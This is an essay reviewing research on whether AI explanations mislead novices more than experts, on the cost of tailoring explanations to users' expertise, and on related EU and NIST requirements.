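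This account is plausible but untested in the skin experiments. Xu and colleagues measured diagnoses and confidence, which could be the same whether a person now sees an irregular border or merely trusts the AI. A simple test would be to show the text to only some people, then ask everyone to rate how irregular the border is. If the text changes novices' ratings more than experts', that would be good evidence that it affects how novices see the mole.

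### The expertise reversal effect

Research on teaching offers another possible reason. In the expertise reversal effect, guidance that helps beginners becomes less useful, or even harmful, as they learn more. Wikipedia's *Expertise reversal effect* summarizes the early evidence, which Kalyuga, Ayres, Chandler and Sweller reviewed in 2003. In the best-known case, students who know little learn more from worked examples, which show each step of a solution, than from solving problems themselves. As their knowledge grows, solving problems becomes more effective.

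The researchers found similar reversals with other teaching methods. Beginners learned more when the text explaining a diagram was built into the diagram, while more advanced students did better with only one of the two. Beginners also learned more from studying a procedure than from imagining it, and the opposite was true of more advanced students.

The usual explanation is that working memory is limited. A beginner needs guidance to avoid being overwhelmed, but an advanced student already has a way of solving the problem, and reconciling it with the guidance takes effort. Wikipedia notes that many of the studies measure this effort by asking students how hard a task felt, which may be inaccurate, and that differences in motivation could also explain the results.

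This predicts that AI explanations will help novices and slow down or distract experts, even when both the advice and the explanation are correct. The primary care doctors diagnosing skin disease did gain least with text, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. In other experiments, dermatologists and radiologists have improved with explanations. In the study by Khanna and colleagues, explanations still helped the stronger but unsure students when the AI was right. These students' large losses came when the AI was wrong, which suggests the explanations misled rather than overloaded them.

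Applying this research to AI advice also raises a more basic problem. A worked example in a textbook is almost always correct, so students learn something by believing it. Someone given advice by an AI has to decide whether to believe it, and believing a wrong diagnosis is a mistake however well the AI explains it. Teaching experiments also usually test what students can do later without help, while most experiments on AI advice measure the decisions people make with the explanation in front of them.

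So the effect might explain why some experts do better without explanations, but not why explanations would mislead novices. If anything, it predicts novices should benefit most.

### Explanations for people who know the answer and people who don't

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) does report the pattern that expertise reversal predicts. High-school graduates saw difficult math, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers. Each person judged whether each of eight answers was right (four were) and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

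The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five kinds of support. One group saw only the model's answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the long reasoning text the model had produced before answering, a summary of that text, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different model wrote the arguments afterward.

Before seeing the AI's answer, people said whether they knew the answer immediately, might be able to solve the problem with more time, or couldn't solve it. This makes it possible to compare familiar and unfamiliar problems:

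| Support | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy: knew the answer | Accuracy: might solve it | Accuracy: couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
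| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the answer were less accurate with every kind of explanation than with none, while everyone else was more accurate with every kind. But few people said they knew the answer. The percentages imply that this group made about 35 judgments without an explanation, with 80.0% accuracy, and about 61 across the four kinds of explanation, with 72% accuracy. The 8-point difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ .4).

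On the other problems, explanations raised accuracy from 47% to 58% (p ≈ .01). The interaction is about 19 points (p ≈ .06). The p-values are calculated as if every judgment were independent, but each person made eight, so the evidence is probably weaker than they suggest. People who said they knew the answer also had to write it down before seeing the AI's, which might have changed how they responded to the explanation.

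Explanations could mislead novices without lowering their accuracy much. Without explanations, people who didn't know the answer were about 50% accurate. Half of the AI's answers were right, so someone persuaded to accept every answer would also have scored 50%. How often people accepted wrong answers is therefore a better sign of whether they were misled.

The argument for the answer increased acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, which is well within chance, and of right answers by about 14. People rated it the most helpful explanation for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had produced the answer. Yet it was the least useful explanation for people who couldn't solve the problem, who were right only 51.2% of the time with it. This is modest evidence for the fluency account, since people liked the text but those who most needed help learned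 little from it.

Arguments for and against helped people somewhat more to tell right answers from wrong ones. They increased acceptance of right answers by 7 points and reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 7, though neither change is statistically significant on its own. Palod and colleagues call this the only format that improved both rates, but in their own figures the summary also improved both, by smaller amounts. The full reasoning gave the same overall accuracy, 60.4%.

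The study's main measure, false trust, is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, so its denominator differs from that of over-reliance. Among people who couldn't solve the problem, false trust was 54.3% with the answer alone, 53.6% with the argument for it, 45.9% with both sides and 43.9% with the full reasoning.

Hearing both sides might help novices by giving them objections that an expert would think of alone. This fits the idea that novices have nothing to check the explanation against. For people who already know the answer, an argument against it might only create doubt, and their accuracy was lowest with this format. But that result comes from about 13 judgments, so it may be due to chance.

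Mentioning an alternative is probably not enough to keep an explanation from misleading novices. In one version of the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, the AI gave probabilities for two drugs and discussed both in its explanation before favoring one. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points in this version, compared with 3.1 points when the AI recommended a single drug. The students may have read the discussion of both drugs as a reason to trust the conclusion.

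### Which causes researchers have tested

Two teams stated their predictions about persuasion in advance. Nah and Benbasat compared novices with experts but gave everyone the same explanations, while Marusich and colleagues varied how persuasive the text was but didn't compare novices with experts. Neither experiment therefore tested the theory's central prediction, that fluency matters more to people who can't judge the content.

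Dikmen and Burns came closest to testing whether people need independent knowledge, because they gave that knowledge to only some novices. Their result shows that knowledge can change how people treat an AI's advice, but not that it helps them see through a bad explanation. In discussing their results, Xu and colleagues proposed that doctors check explanations while lay people use them as evidence, that fluent text persuades lay people, and that named features change what they see. Their experiments did not test any of these ideas separately. Researchers have tested expertise reversal many times in teaching, but Palod and colleagues did not set out to test it with AI advice.

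One experiment with lay people could test the first three accounts together. Researchers could teach a random half of them how often harmless moles are asymmetric. Everyone would then read the same reasons, in either polished or clumsy sentences, and rate how irregular the mole's border looks before making a diagnosis. If the lesson reduces over-reliance, missing knowledge is part of the problem. If polished sentences increase over-reliance mainly among people who didn't get the lesson, fluency is also part of the problem. Comparing these ratings with those of a group that sees no text would show whether the explanation changes how irregular the border looks.

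## Whether explanations should be fitted to the user's expertise

If novices and experts make different mistakes with the same explanation, it seems natural to give them different ones. A doctor might get a one-line reason, and a lay person a longer one that mentions its weaknesses. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Novices and experts make different errors when they see the same explanation.
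2. Their difference in expertise causes the difference in errors.
3. A system can tell novices from experts.
4. Giving each group its own version reduces that group's errors.
5. The benefit is worth the cost.

There is fair evidence that novices tend to follow AI advice more than experts do, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which non-experts were more likely to over-rely on it. But hardly any experiments have shown that an explanation changes novices' and experts' errors by different amounts. It's also unclear how much of this difference is due to expertise, because confidence, motivation, age and room to improve could produce a similar pattern. If people reject good advice because they are overconfident, an explanation designed for experts would often go to the wrong people.

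Tailoring explanations could work even if nobody knows exactly why novices and experts differ. It depends on whether a system can tell the two groups apart well enough and whether the separate versions help.

### Telling novices from experts

Asking users is the easiest way to identify experts, but their answers can mislead. In the Titanic study, almost everyone rated their own knowledge highly, and in the personal finance experiment, the people who rated their skill highest rejected the most good advice. A system that gave self-described experts shorter explanations would therefore give overconfident users the least support.

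Job titles are harder to exaggerate, but they can mislead too. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026) showed four doctors and four nurses a mock-up of an AI that recommends ventilator settings in intensive care. The doctors wanted more detail than the nurses, but they were still training as specialists, while the nurses had each worked in intensive care for at least nine years and said they had a lot of experience choosing ventilator settings. The difference is therefore not good evidence that experts want more detail than novices. The doctors had also helped develop the system, which could explain their interest in how it worked.

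A short test measures skill directly, but the result of a very short one depends mostly on luck. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked people three two-option questions and counted anyone who got at least two right as knowing the task. Someone who guesses every answer has a 50% chance of passing. The system also kept a running score for each topic, but that score seems to have included questions people answered with the AI's help, so it partly reflected that help rather than their own skill.

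A system can also observe what people do with its advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that a person's rate of over-reliance stayed stable during the experiment but was hard to predict from personality questionnaires. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues therefore tried probe questions in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (2025). On these questions, the AI deliberately gave wrong advice. In their first experiment, 147 people solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give sick aliens. After two probes, which took about six minutes, the researchers could predict with 92% accuracy whether someone was in the more over-reliant half of participants.

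The 92% accuracy is probably too optimistic. The over-reliance the researchers predicted came from the first half of the same session and seems to include people's answers to the probes themselves. They tested each of four kinds of probe on different people, so the 92% may come from only about 37 participants, in which case the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 79% to 97%.

Probes would be harder to use in a hospital, which can't give doctors bad advice about real patients to see who follows it. It could use old cases with known outcomes, but doctors might be more careful if they knew it was a test.

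Probes also don't measure expertise. The participants were all new to treating aliens, but they differed in how readily they accepted wrong advice. This could be an advantage, because a system that can identify the people who make an error doesn't need to identify the cause. But its explanations would then be fitted to people's behavior, and two people with the same expertise could get different versions.

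### How accurate the sorting has to be

Misjudging a user's expertise matters little if the resulting explanation is only slightly less helpful, but it matters more if that explanation does harm. For example, a one-line reason might harm a novice who needed to be told its weaknesses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people's accuracy rises by 3 percentage points with the version meant for them and falls by 5 points with the version meant for the other group, compared with a uniform explanation. If the system sorts a share *a* of people correctly, the average change in accuracy is:

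3a − 5(1 − a) = 8a − 5

Tailoring is better than the uniform explanation only if the system sorts more than 62.5% of people correctly. In general, the share sorted correctly has to be above harm ÷ (harm + gain), where harm is how much worse a person does than with the uniform explanation when sorted incorrectly, and gain is how much better they do when sorted correctly.

An average gain can still hide harm to one group. Suppose that half of the users are novices, who get 55% of two-option questions right, and half are experts, who get 80% right. The system sorts them with a short test:

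| Test | Novices sorted correctly | Experts sorted correctly | Change for novices | Change for experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 questions, 2 right to pass | 43% | 90% | −1.6 points | +2.2 points |
| 10 questions, 7 right to pass | 73% | 88% | +0.9 | +2.0 |

With a three-question test, the system sorts 66% of people correctly and average accuracy rises by 0.3 points. But most novices pass the test and get the experts' version, so novices do worse than they would if everyone got the same explanation. With ten questions, both groups gain. A radiologist who will use the system for years could reasonably answer ten questions first, but someone who wants advice about one mole probably wouldn't bother.

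### Changing the detail or the format

Sorting users accurately by expertise helps only if the explanations written for each group work. One proposal is to give experts less detail. *Do Novice and Expert Users of Clinical Decision Support Tools Need Different Explanations?* (2020) describes a phone app for wound care. A clinician who isn't a wound specialist photographs the wound, and the app recommends a treatment and explains which rules led to the recommendation. The researchers proposed a verbose version of this explanation and a "gist" version, which gives the main point.

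They hypothesized that novices prefer the verbose version and experts prefer the gist. Confirming these preferences wouldn't show that either group makes better decisions about wounds with the version it prefers.

When Jung and colleagues offered intensive-care staff three displays of the patient data behind a recommendation, the doctors chose the fullest, which listed every value and when it was recorded, while the nurses chose the briefest. This agrees with the wound-care hypothesis if the nurses are the experts because of their long experience, but contradicts it if the doctors are.

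The doctors unanimously rejected one kind of simplified explanation, an if-then rule that approximated how the AI reached its recommendation. They worried that less expert users would learn the rule and apply it, although nobody had validated it clinically. This sensible worry suggests that simple explanations may be riskiest for the people who seem to need them most. But the evidence comes from discussions with eight people who made no treatment decisions, so it doesn't show which version leads to fewer errors.

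Guidance that helps beginners can hinder more advanced students. This expertise reversal effect gives a better reason to think that the amount of detail matters. According to Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a recent meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and others drew on 60 studies of the effect, but those studies are about learning, not about catching an AI's mistakes.

Another option is to change the format, for example by giving novices text and experts charts. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared formats, though without sorting people by expertise. It used Bayesian optimization, a method for finding good settings for a process in as few tries as possible. Explanations improved people's performance and understanding, but the format made no detectable difference. The paper concludes that designers can choose formats to suit users' preferences.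 That's reasonable if the formats are equally good, but then fitting them to expertise wouldn't reduce anyone's errors.

The best format may depend more on the task than on the user. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of support with an AI that was right 60% of the time. On logic questions from the US law school admission test, people were right 48.5% of the time when they saw only the AI's answer and 72.5% when they also saw a text explanation. With the explanation, they accepted more of the AI's right answers (89.2% versus 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5% versus 27.5%).

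On puzzles about abstract visual patterns, text explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. People who saw them corrected only 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, the lowest rate for any kind of support, although the differences between formats were not quite statistically significant (p = .055).

This could be because people can check a verbal argument against the words of the question more easily than they can check a description of a visual pattern. But the tasks also used different AI models, and only 20 people saw each kind of support on each task. Even so, the gain on the logic questions was very large, at 24 percentage points. A designer who can tailor only one thing might do better to fit the explanation to the task.

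### Changing the timing or the amount

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting text explanations only when a person's trust in the AI is low. An explanation could then keep the person from rejecting good advice, and they might still be skeptical enough to read it critically. When trust is already high, the same text could encourage over-reliance.

This approach times explanations to the person's state of mind, which can change from one case to the next. A dermatologist who had just seen the AI make a silly mistake would get an explanation, while one who was impressed with the AI would not. Another way to change the timing is to show the AI's advice only after people have made their own decision, but in the skin experiments this made little difference to the final accuracy of lay people or doctors.

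Giving people less to read doesn't seem to make them more careful. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, the researchers hoped that partial explanations would make people think harder. They asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 to correct spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. Most people can check an explanation of a spelling mistake, so a fuller one gives them more to check. In the mole example, a fuller explanation might only give a lay person more reasons to believe the wrong diagnosis.

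A system can also leave out the recommendation. De Vries, Franke and Schrills tested this in *Can Less Be More?* (2025) with 11 doctors and 10 medical students, who each used two systems to diagnose children's forearm fractures and choose treatments. One system recommended a diagnosis and treatment and gave its reasons. The other gave feedback on the diagnoses and treatments the user was considering, but made no single recommendation.

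De Vries and colleagues conclude that only novices tend to over-rely on the system without a single recommendation. But they found no significant difference between novices and experts on any measure and rejected all their hypotheses. They base the conclusion on a medium-sized difference between the two groups in how changing the system affected accuracy when the system was wrong (p = .211).

The novices' own accuracy in those cases fell by an average of 0.70 on the study's scale, but the standard error was also about 0.70, so this is little evidence of a real decline. An experiment would need about 100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the groups as large as the one in the study.

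The paper is also inconsistent about which system did better. Its method section implies that novices were less accurate without a recommendation, but a note under the results table implies the opposite. The note is probably wrong, because the discussion matches the method section. The abstract and the discussion also differ on whether the system without a recommendation made experts feel more or less aware of how it processed information.

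None of this rules out a real difference between novices and experts. But the systems differed in much more than their explanations, so even a clear result would have been about how much of the decision to automate.

### Trials of tailored and uniform support

The most useful trial would sort people by domain expertise, randomly give half of them an explanation fitted to their level and the other half a uniform one, and compare their decisions. No such trial seems to exist. The closest ones fit AI support to other traits of the user, or to several traits at once.

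In the experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, people chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictitious person, such as a cook who wanted to become more flexible. For each decision, the system could give no help, an explanation without an answer, an answer with an explanation, or help on request. It chose among these based on the topic, whether the AI was right, and the person's skill and need for cognition (how much they enjoy thinking hard). The researchers had used data from 142 earlier participants to work out which kind of help was best in each situation.

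In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, participants were significantly more accurate when the system chose the help expected to maximize their accuracy than when it always gave an answer with an explanation. According to Harvard's engineering school, people with this adaptive support often did better than either people or the AI alone.

This is good evidence that adapting support can improve decisions, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from adapting to the person. The AI was wrong 28.6% of the time, and the system had information on which answers were wrong and could withhold them.

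Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone is right 60% of the time without advice, 90% with right advice and 30% with wrong advice. If the system always shows the AI's answer, people's accuracy is:

0.714 × 90% + 0.286 × 30% = 72.8%

If it withholds every wrong answer, their accuracy is:

0.714 × 90% + 0.286 × 60% = 81.4%

That is a gain of 8.6 percentage points from a system that has no information about the user. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that a real system wouldn't have exact information about when it was wrong. To measure the benefit of fitting support to people, they would need to compare their system with one that also had this information but gave everyone the same support.

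Swaroop and colleagues tested a simpler kind of tailoring in their second experiment, with 526 people. They used two probe questions to sort people into over-reliers and others, and designed a version for each group. The over-reliers' version showed the AI's advice before people answered, but hid it whenever it was completely wrong. The other version always showed the advice, usually before people answered. The researchers then randomly assigned people to get their own group's version, the other group's version, or one of two kinds of support that ignored the sorting:

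| Support | Over-reliers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Own group's version | +3 | +5 |
| Other group's version | −3 | +8 |
| AI's advice always shown first | −3 | +9 |
| Kind of support chosen at random for each puzzle | −10 | +9 |

(The figures are percentage points above or below the AI's own score.)

Over-reliers scored about 6 points higher with their own version than when they always saw the AI's advice first (p = .006). The others didn't benefit from their own version. Across all participants, the four kinds of support did not differ significantly (p = .11).

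Based on the table, if everyone got the over-reliers' version, over-reliers would probably score 3 points above the AI and the others 8 points above it, for an average of about 5.7 points above. Giving each group its own version produced an average of about 4.1. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the others solved puzzles about 11 seconds faster with the over-reliers' version than with their own (p < .001) and found the AI more helpful. Giving everyone the same version may therefore have been the best choice in this experiment, though in practice no system could hide all of the AI's wrong answers.

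### When a better fit makes the AI more persuasive

Tailoring could increase over-reliance if people find an explanation more persuasive when it seems relevant to them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. They had chosen stocks that were about equally good investments, so no ranking was clearly right.

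For some people, the AI adapted its arguments to their values and demographic background. The evidence and the recommendation stayed the same, but the share of people who reconsidered their ranking rose from 35.0% to 59.2%. Adapting the AI's tone to their personality had no reliable effect. People felt more influenced by the adapted arguments but didn't rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy. In an exploratory analysis, people who reported less investment expertise seemed easier to sway.

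Rahman and colleagues did not adapt the arguments to people's expertise, and moving toward the AI wasn't a mistake in their study because there was no right answer. A designer writing for novices might choose familiar examples and address the reader's own concerns. If that makes novices follow the AI more, it would also increase their over-reliance. A user satisfaction survey might not reveal the problem, since ratings of the AI hardly changed in the study.

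Designers could avoid some of this by giving novices the knowledge they lack instead of more relatable arguments. For the mole, the explanation could add that harmless moles are often asymmetric, and give reasons for and against the diagnosis. These additions might make novices less likely to follow wrong advice, but it isn't obvious that novices need a separate version, since a dermatologist could skip the sentence about asymmetry in a second or two.

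### The case for one version

Improving the explanation that all users see may help everyone, and designers can do it without sorting users by expertise. When Mishra and colleagues added text explanations to advice on used-car prices, the odds of a correct decision rose by about 16%, although the result was only just significant (the 95% confidence interval runs from no change to a 33% increase). The gain was 3.8 percentage points when the AI gave separate advice for each type of information and 2.1 points when it combined them into one answer. Text combined with charts also helped lay people more than charts alone.

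Someone who favors tailoring could reply that these are averages, mostly from lay people, and that a common version might help novices while slowing experts down. That's a good reason to test the common version on both groups and report the results separately. If it works for both, the case for separate versions is weak.

A uniform explanation could also let experts catch mistakes for novices. *Towards Human Cognition Level-based Experiment Design for Counterfactual Explanations (XAI)* (Suffian, Khan and Bogliolo, 2022) proposes a system that shows both groups the same explanation and lets anyone ask for a simpler one. If novices accept an explanation that experts reject, the system treats it as invalid and revises it. Nobody has tested the proposal, but the idea is sensible, because experts can't object to an explanation they never see. Designers who prefer separate versions could get some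 of the same benefit by paying experts to review the novices' explanations.

Designers can also let users choose how much detail they see. Jung and colleagues put a confidence score and warnings about unusual data next to the recommendation, with more detail on a second screen. The doctors found the second screen useful and the nurses mostly didn't want it, so making it optional could suit both.

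But people who need more detail may not ask for it. Buçinca and colleagues found that people with a high need for cognition were more than twice as likely to request optional help as people with a low one. A novice may also think the first screen is enough because they don't know what is missing. Any warning that could change the decision should therefore go on the first screen.

One advantage of letting people choose their explanations is that they can take more than their expertise into account. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2024), in *The AI-DEC*, gave 16 workers in health care, finance and management a set of cards for designing their own explanations. The workers' preferences varied with the AI's role in their work and with their personal values. Two equally expert doctors might want different explanations if one uses an AI that makes suggestions and the other uses an AI that can act on its own.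 The study didn't test whether the workers' designs led to better decisions.

Expertise also changes. A junior doctor who gets the novices' version in January may not need it by December. A system could keep updating its estimate of the user's expertise, as *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* recommends for over-reliance, but the version it chooses can change the behavior it tracks. In the second alien experiment, people whom the probes had not identified as over-reliers followed completely wrong advice 41% of the time when given the version meant for their group, compared with 18% for similar people given randomly chosen support. The version meant for them seems to have made some of them over-rely.

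Frequent updates might not fix this. Swaroop and colleagues found signs that people learn a strategy for using the AI early and keep it, even when the support changes. A system that kept switching versions could therefore leave people with habits that suited the previous version.

People who review a decision need to know which explanation the decision-maker saw. Suppose a nurse changes a ventilator setting after reading a short explanation, and a doctor later reviews the change using a longer version that mentions a missing blood test. The doctor may think the nurse ignored the missing test, when the nurse's version never mentioned it. The system could save the version each person saw, but this would help more in a formal investigation than in a quick conversation at the end of a shift. Showing everyone the same first screen, with optional detail, would make such misunderstandings less likely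 if that screen mentioned the missing test.

### What the rules ask about the audience

The EU's AI Act requires explanations to suit their users but doesn't require separate versions for novices and experts. Jung and colleagues explain that the Act treats AI that supports clinical decisions as high-risk and requires such systems to have interfaces that let people oversee them. Article 13 requires the information supplied with a high-risk system to be comprehensible to its "deployers", the organizations or professionals who use it. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output, override it, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much.

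These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system (National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026).

A hospital could probably meet these requirements with one explanation that both its nurses and doctors understood, or with a separate one for each group. Effective oversight is the harder requirement. According to Harvard SEAS, Buçinca argues that laws of this kind assume a human decision-maker will reduce the AI's errors, which may not happen unless designers plan how the two will work together.

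In 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four voluntary principles of explainable AI. One is that explanations should be meaningful, which means that the intended audience can understand them. NIST recognizes that different audiences need different explanations, and that what people find meaningful may change as they gain experience. This supports fitting explanations to their readers, but being understandable is a weak requirement for a system that gives advice, since even the misleading text about the mole would meet it.
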